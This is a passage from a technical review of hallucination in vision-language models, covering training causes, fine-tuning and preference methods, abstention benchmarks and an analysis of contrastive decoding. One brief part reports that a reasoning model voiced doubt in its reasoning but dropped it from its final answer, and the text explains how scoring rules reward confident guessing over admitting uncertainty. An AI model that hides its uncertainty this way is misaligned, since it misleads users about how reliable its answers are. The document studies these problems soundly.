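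Adding a second encoder of a different kind is more promising. The same study blended CLIP's vectors with those of DINOv2 and retrained LLaVA on the mixture. Increasing DINOv2's share made the model better at visual details up to about 75 percent, but worse at following instructions, with a sharp drop at 87.5 percent. This trade-off makes sense because CLIP learned from captions, so its vectors are already close to something a language model can use, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. Keeping the two sets of tokens separate and interleaving them by their position in the image avoided most of the trade-off, so the model got better at visual details and still followed instructions.

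Developers can also remove the separate encoder and let the language model learn from pixels directly. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) uses drone photographs of power lines to compare how much of a scene's structure can be reconstructed from different models' visual tokens. Fuyu and Gemma 4, which have no encoder, scored 0.65 and 0.31 on a scale where randomly shuffled tokens score about zero. InternVL and Qwen3-VL, which have encoders, scored about 0.1 and 0.02. The paper treats easier reconstruction as a privacy risk, since the tokens could reveal the user's picture. It could be an advantage for hallucination, because less of the image is lost before it reaches the language model.

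These reconstruction scores do not measure whether it reduces hallucination in practice. Preserving information about a thin leash in the tokens does not help if the language model fails to use it. Qwen2.5-VL is a reason for caution. Its developers trained its encoder specifically for the model and kept adjusting it during pretraining, while LLaVA's developers used CLIP off the shelf. Yet in the study by Veikherman and colleagues, the right answer was still present in the visual tokens for most of the questions about colour, material and shape that Qwen got wrong.

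## What training contributes, and what changing it does

Training sets the weights that determine how a model uses its visual tokens, so it is a likely cause when a model ignores information that the tokens contain. There are three ways training can teach a model to guess. Some objects appear together so often in the data that the model learns to predict one from the other. Some captions name details that the model cannot see. And many objectives and tests score a correct guess higher than an answer that admits uncertainty.

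### Learning to guess from captions

For most of its training, a model learns to predict the next word of a caption or answer that someone else wrote. Suppose its encoder cannot resolve leashes, and 80 percent of the training captions for street photographs with dogs mention one. The average loss at that word is

$$-\big[\,q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $q=0.8$ is the share of captions that mention a leash and $p$ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when $p=q$. Training therefore pushes the model towards 80 percent for every such dog, and greedy decoding then writes "leash" every time. No caption has to be wrong for this to happen, because the guess is the best prediction available from what the model receives.

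The same thing can happen with objects the model could see, if their usual surroundings predict them almost as well. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), gives the example of a model that reports a microwave in a kitchen because microwaves often appear with refrigerators. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, found traces of this in the scores for individual words. When a scene contained a remote control but no TV or laptop, the words "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than words for other absent objects that rarely appear with a remote control. More data helps with such associations but doesn't remove them, since rare combinations stay rare in a larger collection.

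Web captions are also often inaccurate, and LLaVA's developers had GPT-4 write much of their instruction data from text, without the image. Liu argues that GPT-4 added objects and spatial relations that the text did not specify. A model trained on such answers learns to include details that the picture does not support.

It is less clear how much errors in training captions contribute to hallucination. In an appendix, the 2025 version of *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* uses CHAIR to check LLaVA-1.5's training captions. It finds almost no invented objects in them, but many in the model's own captions for the same images. This suggests that LLaVA wasn't simply copying errors. However, the check may favor the training captions, because GPT-4 wrote them from COCO's labels and human captions, which CHAIR also uses as its reference.

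A third problem with the data is that most instruction examples are about things in the image, and few have "no" as the right answer. Liu suggests that this is why early models answered "yes" to almost any question, as LLaVA did on POPE.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models would guess even if trained on perfect data. Their argument covers both pretraining and tests.

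The first part compares writing with sorting. Mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and use a language model to sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also write false statements:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements whose validity it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies at the threshold. The last two terms are usually small because there are far more false statements than valid ones (a person has one correct birthday and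 364 wrong ones) and because pretraining tends to reduce $\delta$.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell correct ones from incorrect ones unless it has memorised them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because a system that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. However, that system's probabilities would match its training text poorly.

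Later training could teach the model to admit doubt, and the second part of the argument explains why it often doesn't. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then pays only if

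$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,$$

which is true exactly when $p>t$. With $t=0.75$, an error costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

The same researchers later tested how scoring affects the apparent value of a fix. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* (2026), they asked four leading models 4,326 factual questions twice each and replaced the answer with an abstention if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent but also cut right answers from 71 to 61 percent. Judged by accuracy, the fix appears to make the model worse, but with a one-point penalty for errors, the model's score rises from 0.43 to 0.52. The questions were text only, but the method is a form of post-processing because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the usual score hides its benefit.

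### How far the argument carries over to images

The mathematics allows for images, since a prompt can include one. For questions with one right answer among $C$ choices, Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{err}\ge 2\Big(1-\frac1C\Big)\,\mathrm{opt}$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error rate that any sorter built from that type of model can reach. A yes-or-no question has $C=2$, so the error rate is at least $\mathrm{opt}$. If a leash leaves no trace in the visual tokens, even the best sorter is wrong half the time, and so is the model on a balanced test. This is the same limit that the data-processing inequality gives.

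The birthday argument applies less well to visual hallucination. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, but it can recognise a dog in a photograph it has never seen, because dogs look alike. Many visual hallucinations are closer to another of the paper's examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The answer was in the prompt, and a related model that spells out the word step by step gets it right. A better model can avoid errors of this kind.

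The argument about scoring applies directly to POPE, which gives no credit for "I can't tell", but not to CHAIR, which ignores omissions and so rewards caution.

When a picture lacks the answer, models behave as the argument predicts. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, asked eleven models questions about ordinary photographs, half of which didn't contain the necessary evidence. The eight open models declined to answer only 11.4 percent of the unanswerable questions on average, and the three closed models 16.3 percent. Yet a simple score computed from the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL, one of the open models, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90.

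Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found the same gap with video in *TRAPSBench*. They simulated physical scenes, such as balls falling through pegs, and built 1,404 pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable case. In half of the pairs, the unanswerable case uses a different video, where a wall hides the outcome or the recording stops too early. In the other half, the two cases share a video, but one of the questions can't be answered. Classifiers could predict from a model's internal vectors whether a question was answerable, with an AUROC of up to 0.91, but the models usually answered the unanswerable questions anyway. Adding a single direction to the vectors at one layer made the models abstain more, and subtracting it made them abstain less.

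He and Chen suspect that training rewards answering so consistently that the model's uncertainty never shows in its output. That is plausible, but these tests used finished models and didn't vary the scoring rule during training.

### Hallucinating about familiar images

If a shortage of training examples caused hallucination, models should do well on images they have already trained on. Li, Zhou and colleagues built the POPEv2 benchmark to test this. They took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which many developers train on, and covered one object in each with a black rectangle. The object had to fill between 5 and 25 percent of the image, and people checked that it was no longer visible. The model must say whether the object is there in both the original photograph and the covered version.

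LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters confirmed 95.4 percent of the visible objects but correctly answered "no" for only 49.0 percent of the covered ones. The 13-billion version reached 51.0 percent, and a variant that adds DINOv2 as a second encoder reached 52.8 percent. Qwen2-VL did better, but its accuracy fell with size, from 94.2 percent with 2 billion parameters to 77.8 percent with 7 billion and 64.2 percent with 72 billion. Perhaps a larger language model is better at inferring what belongs behind the rectangle.

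That possibility also complicates the benchmark. A person who sees a woman and a girl looking at a black rectangle on a desk might guess that it hides a laptop. The question "Is there a laptop in the image?" means something slightly different when part of the image is obviously covered. The error rate on untouched photographs could be much lower.

The researchers also conclude that models hallucinate more often on images seen in training, but the evidence for this is weaker. They built a similar test from COCO's validation images, and LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 on those than on its training images. They compared only this model, and the two sets of images may differ in difficulty.

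To find where the error arises, Li, Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes to detect a dog from LLaVA-1.5's internal vectors, using 7,000 ordinary photographs, half with a dog. They then tested the probes on 177 photographs with the dog covered. Probes on the encoder's output were right every time. The least accurate probes, on image vectors deep in the language model, were right 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.8 percent for the model's own answers. The researchers attribute the error to the model's output layer, or head.

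The gap is real, but the head may not be its cause. The probes averaged the vectors of many tokens, while the head receives only the last token's vector, so information could be lost before reaching the head. The probes also had only one object to learn. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5's wrong "yes" is already detectable in the middle of the network, long before the head.

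Whatever the exact location, retraining only the head helped. The remedy, called Obliviate, has the model write new captions for images from its own training data. A program compares them with the reference captions and cuts out each clause that introduces an invented object, such as "The room also contains a clock". Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AR}}+\alpha\sum_{h}\log p_\theta(h\mid v,x,y_{<h})$$

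where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AR}}$ is the usual next-word loss on correct answers, $h$ is an invented clause and $y_{<h}$ is the text before it. Lowering the second term makes the invented clauses less probable, while the first term preserves the model's ability to write. The method updates about 2 percent of the weights. For LLaVA-NeXT, the name the paper uses for LLaVA-1.6, it took 10 GPU-hours, compared with 26 for retraining the whole model.

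After Obliviate, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 said "no" to 84.2 percent of covered objects on POPEv2, up from 49.0 percent. Its F1 rose only from 77.4 to 82.9, so the share of visible objects it confirmed must have fallen from 95.4 to about 82 percent. Part of the gain therefore came from answering "no" more often, even when the object was visible. If the scores for "yes" are normally distributed with the same spread for visible and covered objects, moving the threshold alone would raise accuracy from 72 to about 80 percent, compared with 83 percent for Obliviate.

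Captions are a better test of whether the model improved. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 46.7 to 34.7 percent, and in a separate evaluation GPT-4 rated the model's answers at least as informative as before. Newer models improved much less. LLaVA-NeXT with 13 billion parameters went from 19.7 to 19.0 percent, and Qwen2-VL with 7 billion went from 15.7 to 15.3. The results also depend on the strength $\alpha$. In a smaller run with LLaVA-1.5, a value of 0.02 gave 38.0 percent, but 0.05 gave 49.8 percent, which is worse than no treatment, and the model began to repeat itself.

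### Training with negative examples

A more direct way to address the shortage of "no" answers is to write examples where the question itself is wrong. Liu describes LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions that mixes such examples with ordinary ones. The team that built it gave GPT-4 the positions and descriptions of about 21 regions in each photograph, and GPT-4 wrote several types of misleading instructions, along with an explanation of the error. For the street photograph, one type might ask about a cat that isn't there, and another might ask why the dog in it is green. A third type gets a piece of general knowledge wrong. The team then fine-tuned existing models on the set in the usual way.

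Liu reports that this reduced hallucination in MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl and improved their results on several public tests. But GPT-4 again worked without the image. Ten experts checked 500 examples and found 85 percent of the answers acceptable, so the models were also trained on some doubtful answers.

Negative examples can also teach a model a shortcut. He and Chen trained small classifiers on older collections of unanswerable questions, giving them only half the information. On one collection, a classifier that never saw the image was right 90 percent of the time about which questions were unanswerable. A model trained on such data might learn to spot these questions without using the image. For their own collection, He and Chen used unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording gave the answer away.

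Their training method, Rep2Act, makes the model commit itself before it answers. It first writes A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then its reasoning, then the response. One part of the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\gamma-s\,(v_A-v_U)\big)$$

where $v_A$ and $v_U$ are the scores of the two letters and $s$ is $+1$ for an answerable question and $-1$ otherwise. The loss reaches zero only when the right letter leads by at least $\gamma$. Another part penalises a response that contradicts the letter.

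Retraining raised the smallest Qwen2.5-VL's share of correct decisions about whether to answer from 56.7 to 86.3 percent on 300 test questions. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the 41 remaining errors were needless refusals. The skill transferred only partly to an outside benchmark, where the retrained model had an F1 of 53.3, about one point above GPT-4o.

A prompt can achieve some of this without training. When He and Chen asked the same kinds of models directly whether a question was answerable, the closed models identified 94.9 percent of the unanswerable ones, but also rejected almost a third of the questions they could have answered. *Dr. No* (2026), which compares ways of making models abstain, similarly reports that telling models to abstain when unsure made them refuse more questions of both kinds.

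### Preference optimisation

With negative examples, a model learns from one good answer at a time. Preference optimisation shows it a good and a bad answer to the same image. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text. Call the better answer $y_w$ and the worse one $y_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid v,x)}\right)$$

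averaged over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes from that copy.

For the street photograph, $y_w$ could be "A woman stands with a bicycle and a dog" and $y_l$ could be "A woman sits on a bench with a dog". At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the first caption and halves the probability of the second, the loss falls to 0.626.

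The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall even if both captions become less probable, as long as the bad one drops more. The formula also doesn't require the model to use the image. The model could lower the loss by avoiding the word "bench" in every caption, which would reduce hallucinated benches but also omit real ones from captions.

Li, Zhou and colleagues compared two DPO-style methods, HA-DPO and POVID, with Obliviate on the smaller LLaVA-1.5. In the table, the informativeness score comes from GPT-4's rating of answers to a separate set of questions.

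| | Captions with an invented object | Covered objects correctly denied | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 46.7% | 49.0% | 2.19 |
| HA-DPO | 39.9% | 53.6% | 1.98 |
| POVID | 48.1% | 62.8% | 2.08 |
| Obliviate | 34.7% | 84.2% | 2.20 |

HA-DPO removed about one in seven of the faulty captions, but it made the model's answers less informative. POVID helped with covered objects but made captions slightly worse. Both methods also need pairs of answers reliably labelled to show which is better. The team that developed Obliviate made this comparison, so they may have tuned HA-DPO and POVID less than their own method. Still, a drop in informativeness is expected from a method that can succeed by making answers vaguer.

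### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. For some visual tasks, a program can compute the reward by checking a count, comparing a transcription with the text on a sign, or measuring how well a predicted box covers an object.

A common procedure has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group:

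$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less. Suppose the model counts the bicycles in the street photograph eight times and gets it right five times. Each right answer has an $A_i$ of about $+0.77$ and each wrong one about $-1.29$. If one of the three failures is "I can't tell", it also gets $-1.29$, the same as a count that includes a nonexistent bicycle. Training therefore creates the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe for tests.

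*HumblePRM* (2026) addresses this with a reward model that scores the individual steps of an answer, separately for whether each step describes the image correctly and whether the stated confidence fits the evidence. The paper reports that models trained this way abstain considerably more often on ambiguous images than models rewarded only for the final answer, with roughly similar accuracy on clear images. However, someone has to label the reasoning step by step, and a reward model can make mistakes that a program checking a count would not.

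Models that reason at length before answering, an ability that developers train largely with reinforcement learning, also provide indirect evidence. Pramono and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-VL on their unanswerable cases. The standard version abstained in 38 percent of cases and the reasoning version in 29 percent. In about a quarter of the reasoning version's fabricated answers that judges examined, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse, abstaining in 49 percent of cases when it reasoned and 34 percent when it didn't. So reasoning doesn't have a fixed effect on guessing, and how developers train it probably matters.

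### Newer models hallucinate less, for reasons nobody has separated

Developers combine most of these changes when they build a new model. Bendre and colleagues measured the result by testing three models on the same 500 COCO images, with the same request for a detailed description and greedy decoding. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2025.

| | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned |
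|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.8% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3 | 29.4% | 8.1% |

The rate fell by about half in two years, a bigger change than any of the retraining methods above achieved on LLaVA-1.5's captions. The comparison isn't enough to establish that better training caused the drop.

One obstacle is caption length. All three models could write up to 1,024 tokens, but if Qwen2.5-VL stops sooner, it will have fewer faulty captions. Stopping early could also explain the fall in the invented share of objects, because inventions tend to come late in a caption. Evidence from slightly older models suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL had far fewer faulty captions than LLaVA-1.5 (15.7 against 46.7 percent), and its answers on the separate question test scored much higher for informativeness (3.55 against 2.19).

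The other obstacle is that Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 differ in their encoders, connectors, language models and image resolution as well as their training data. To isolate the effect of training, someone would have to train the same architecture on each model's data. That is expensive at this scale, since even the earlier Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The trend also doesn't show that outside fixes have become unnecessary. The editing method of Zohrabi and colleagues lowered the rate of the older LLaVA-1.5 to 17.6 percent, below the newer models' rates here. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but a better model and a good outside fix seem to have effects of similar size.

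### Leading models in 2026

Captions of everyday photographs are now a fairly easy test for the best models. Missing evidence remains harder. The August 2026 results from Pramono and colleagues cover sixteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since. The main score is

$$\text{accuracy}\times\max\big(0,\ \text{correct abstentions}-\text{needless abstentions}\big)$$

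with each quantity as a share between 0 and 1. A model that never abstains scores zero, and so does one that always does. The table gives percentages for a selection of the models, first with a plain question and then with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient.

| | Accuracy, plain question | Correct abstentions, plain question | Correct abstentions, with instruction | Needless abstentions, with instruction |
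|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 35 | 71 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 30 | 83 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72 | 18 | 64 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70 | 38 | 66 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47 | 43 | 76 | 25.6 |

With a plain question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at only 0.292 out of 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than its predecessor but slightly less likely to abstain. Adding the one-sentence instruction to the prompt raised its score from 0.199 to 0.564 without changing its weights or its accuracy. The instruction worked far less well for Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, which then refused a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

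When the researchers examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, between 87 and 99 percent presented something the video didn't show as if it were in the video. These answers are hallucinations even if one accepts that a model isn't hallucinating when it gives a best guess the user may have wanted, such as where a ball will land after the video ends.

Models were much better at detecting a false premise in the question than missing footage in the video. When the video stopped too early, GPT-5 Pro abstained 0.4 percent of the time. When the video was complete but the question contained a false premise, such as a ball of a colour that didn't exist, it abstained 23.8 percent of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 6.5 and 54.6 percent.

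## Changing how the model chooses its words

A model picks its words by comparing scores, and anyone with access to those scores can change them before it picks. This takes no training data or new weights, so researchers have proposed many ways to do it. The most popular is contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores from a second run on a degraded input. Two teams have since tested whether it works for the reason its inventors gave and found that it mostly doesn't. Critics of post-processing have no stronger evidence than this, but it may not apply to other methods that leave the weights unchanged, because they work differently.

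### Subtracting the score from a degraded input

The idea is that the language prior shows most clearly when the model can barely see the picture. For each candidate token, the method combines two scores:

$$s_{\text{new}}(y)=(1+\alpha)\,s(y)-\alpha\,s^{*}(y)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the token's normal score, $s^{*}(y)$ is its score in the degraded run, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, usually 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is the normal score plus the difference $s(y) - s^{*}(y)$. This should raise words whose scores depend on the picture relative to words that score well without it.

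Suppose the model is describing the street photograph, which shows a dog but no bench, and has just written "The woman stands next to a". These made-up scores show what the subtraction does:

| Next word | Real photograph | Degraded photograph | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| bench | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| dog | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| sonnet | −4.0 | −14.0 | 6.0 |

"Dog" overtakes "bench", as intended. But "sonnet" beats them both, only because an absurd word became even more absurd when the picture got worse. Contrastive methods therefore add a discard rule, which keeps a token only if

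$$p(y)\ge\beta\,p_{\max}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the token's probability on the real input and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability, so "sonnet", which has less than a thousandth, is ruled out.

The main variants differ in how they degrade the second run. Visual contrastive decoding (Leng et al., 2023) adds random noise to the picture. Instruction contrastive decoding (Wang et al., 2024) puts a misleading role description before the request and leaves the picture unchanged. Self-introspective decoding (Huo et al., 2024) leaves both the picture and the request unchanged, but drops most of the visual tokens after the first few layers and keeps only those that receive the least attention. Its second run takes less compute because it covers fewer layers and far fewer tokens.

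### More correct answers and more invented objects

In tests by Yin and colleagues, the noisy-image method raised accuracy on POPE's random COCO questions by pushing answers towards "yes". Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so the team's published percentages are enough to calculate how many wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers the model gave. The table covers the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on the 3,000 random COCO questions, with error counts rounded to the nearest five.

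| | Accuracy | Share of "yes" | Present objects denied | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 39.2% | 355 | 30 |
| Noisy image | 88.6% | 46.4% | 225 | 115 |
| Token pruning | 87.9% | 42.4% | 295 | 70 |
| Prompt asking for "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 335 | 40 |
| "Yes" whenever it is close | 89.6% | 44.2% | 245 | 70 |

With the noisy-image method, the model invented nearly four times as many objects, and its score on a hallucination benchmark went up.

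The last two rows are controls rather than remedies. The first adds to the prompt a request to answer "yes" if possible. The second changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close, and it beat both contrastive methods here. The first scored a point below the noisy-image method on this model but beat it on the 13-billion-parameter version, 90.2 to 89.2 percent.

The push towards "yes" comes from the degraded run. Contrastive decoding assumes that a model hallucinates more when the picture is bad, but with a noisy picture LLaVA mostly missed objects, and it answered "yes" to only 28.2 percent of these questions. Subtracting a run that leans towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes", whatever is in the picture. Yin and colleagues give the example of a picture of fruit. Asked how many uncut fruits it showed, LLaVA wrongly answered four. With more and more noise,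 it answered three, then two, then none. The answer after contrastive decoding was still four.

A method like this helps only if the model was already too inclined to say "no". On MME, a broader yes-or-no test where LLaVA had no such leaning, the method lowered its perception score from 1,475 to 1,390. *FADE*, a paper by a second team (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found the same weakness, with a drop from 81.5 to 72.0 percent on the adversarial GQA questions.

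### Greedy decoding in disguise

Many papers report larger gains than these because they compare contrastive decoding with sampling. Part of the gain then comes from the discard rule alone. In the cell phone question, "No" had a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent. With $\beta=0.1$, the rule discards any token with a probability below 9.12 percent, which leaves only "No". Sampling then gives the same answer as greedy decoding every time, and the subtraction has no effect on the result.

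Yin and colleagues tested the discard rule alone, without a second run. On the random GQA questions, LLaVA's accuracy was 83.8 percent with plain sampling, 85.4 with the discard rule and 86.6 with the full noisy-image method. On the adversarial questions, the figures were 75.1, 76.3 and 76.4. The rule therefore accounts for over half of the gain on the random questions and nearly all of it on the adversarial ones. The rest of the gain on the random questions came with a rise in "yes" answers from 45.6 to 52.5 percent.

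The misleading-instruction method matched the rule alone to a tenth of a point in accuracy, F1 and share of "yes" answers on all six sets of COCO and A-OKVQA questions. A match this close is suspicious and could be a copying error, but it could also be real, because a misleading instruction changes the model's scores very little.

In longer answers, the rule imitates greedy decoding less closely. Bendre and colleagues measured how much vocabulary two answers share, on a scale from 0 to 1. For LLaVA, the overlap between sampled and greedy answers was 0.34 without the rule and rose to only 0.41 at the usual setting. It reached 0.97 when $\beta$ was 1, which leaves only the top token.

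Even so, the rule had a large effect on captions. The next table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object in their tests on 500 COCO images.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, noisy image | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling, token pruning | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling, discard rule alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
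| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding performs best on every model and needs no second run or other extra computation. A paper that reports a gain only over sampling therefore doesn't show whether its method is better than switching to greedy decoding.

The table doesn't fully isolate the effect of the subtraction, because the contrastive rows use sampling and the bottom row doesn't. Comparing the contrastive rows with the discard rule alone is cleaner, because only the subtraction differs. Adding the noisy-image subtraction made all three models worse, while adding token pruning improved LLaVA by 1.6 points and made the other two worse. Yin and colleagues also combined the subtraction with greedy decoding, and LLaVA's rate rose from 21.6 percent to 25.4 with the noisy image and 24.9 with token pruning.

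Bendre and colleagues then replaced the subtraction with random numbers that had the same average and spread. LLaVA's rate was 57.2 percent with the real noisy-image correction and 51.4 percent with random numbers. For token pruning, the rates were 51.8 percent with the real correction and 51.5 percent with random numbers. If the corrections carried useful information about which objects the model had invented, random numbers should have done worse.

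Guo and colleagues report gains from the noisy-image method that are hard to dismiss. Using greedy decoding throughout, they found that it lowered the hallucination rate from 36.6 to 32.4 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and from 57.4 to 26.6 percent on Qwen3-VL. Their comparison of the Qwen models doesn't include coverage or caption length, so shorter captions might explain the large drop on Qwen3-VL. The method raised the rate from 49.8 to 58.6 percent on LLaVA-1.5 and from 29.2 to 31.4 percent on InternVL3, which is consistent with the critics' findings. The evidence against the method is solid for LLaVA captions, but its effect on Qwen remains unsettled.

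### What the correction does inside the model

To see why the subtraction fails, Bendre and colleagues tracked LLaVA-1.5's answers to 9,000 POPE questions across the model's layers. At each layer, they passed the last token's vector through the output layer and measured how much higher "Yes" scored than "No". They did this for both the real and the degraded input, which shows how far and in which direction the correction moves each answer.

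They also trained linear probes on the same vectors. One probe could detect whether the object was in the picture from layer 8 of 32 onwards, with an AUROC of 0.96. From layer 12, another could predict whether the model was about to hallucinate. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because POPE repeats its questions about present objects at all three difficulty levels, so a probe could have been tested on copies of its training questions. The general finding is still believable, since several other teams have found unused visual information inside these models.

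The correction barely uses that information. The table shows its average effect on the log-odds for questions the model had answered "yes", with positive numbers favouring "yes". The final column shows how many absent objects the model said were present. Its "after" figures are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers.

| | Push on invented objects | Push on real objects | Invented objects pushed towards "yes" | Absent objects confirmed |
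|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% | 257 → about 590 |
| Misleading instruction | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% | 261 → about 220 |
| Token pruning | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% | 261 → about 380 |

The noisy-image method pushed 96.5 percent of the hallucinated answers further in the wrong direction, almost as strongly as it pushed the correct ones. The misleading instruction usually pushed hallucinated answers in the right direction, but the average push was only about a twentieth of the 3.16 log-odds needed to move the typical "yes" to the boundary.

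Bendre and colleagues suggest that the degraded run still contains much of the information about whether the object is there, so the subtraction cancels it out. This explanation fits the misleading instruction well, since that method leaves the picture unchanged and a probe on its degraded run scored 0.94. It fits the noisy image less well, since the probe's score fell to 0.78. For that method, Yin and colleagues' simpler explanation, that noise makes the model say "no", seems sufficient.

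An insensitive test could also produce a null result, so the researchers checked whether theirs could detect a useful correction. They built an artificial correction from the probe's estimate of whether the object was present. In their test, it separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of almost 0.89, compared with 0.52 for the noisy-image correction. The test could also have detected a useful component of 0.15 log-odds in the noisy-image correction, about a twenty-fourth of that correction's average size.

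Next they dropped everything specific to each question and added the same constant to the lead of "yes" over "no" every time. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.9 percent, compared with 85.5 for greedy decoding, 85.0 for both the noisy image and the misleading instruction, and 85.9 for token pruning. They chose the constant using the same questions they scored it on, but a single number fitted to 9,000 questions can't overfit much. A fairer test replaces each of a method's corrections with that method's average correction. This raised accuracy from 85.0 to 86.5 percent for the noisy image and from 85.9 to 86.4 for token pruning, and lowered it by 0.1 points for the misleading instruction. On this benchmark, the part of the correction that depends on the picture either made almost no difference or lowered accuracy.

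Bendre and colleagues' claim that the corrections carry no signal about hallucination is slightly too strong for token pruning. Its push on real objects was about twice its push on invented ones, and its AUROC was 0.69. In captions, they found that most of the invented objects the model wrote had been pushed up. But pushing a word up makes the model more likely to write it, so counting only written words biases the result. In their appendix, they instead count the top ten candidates at every step. By that count, token pruning on LLaVA pushed 61.2 percent of invented objects down and 58.7 percent of real ones up, as its inventors intended. This signal is weak, and on the other two models the method pushed most objects of both kinds up.

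The layer-by-layer analysis covers one model with 7 billion parameters and one benchmark. The caption tests cover three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and leave out the misleading-instruction method. Neither team tested a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

### Newer versions of the contrast

Defenders can reply that the early methods simply chose bad inputs to subtract. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found one flaw in removing the image, which is that it changes the model's next-word probabilities less and less as a caption grows. The subtraction therefore has little effect late in the caption, where invented objects are most common.

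They therefore use two degraded runs. One keeps the picture's least-attended tokens, as in token pruning. The other removes the whole picture and also the words that receive the most attention, in both the request and the answer so far. The combined score is

$$\log p_t=(1+\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\log p_t^{\text{real}}-\alpha_1\log p_t^{(1)}-\alpha_2\log p_t^{(2)}$$

up to normalisation. The first weight, $\alpha_1$, stays at 1. The second is $\alpha_2=e^{0.02t}-1$, so it grows from 0.2 at the tenth token to 6.4 at the hundredth.

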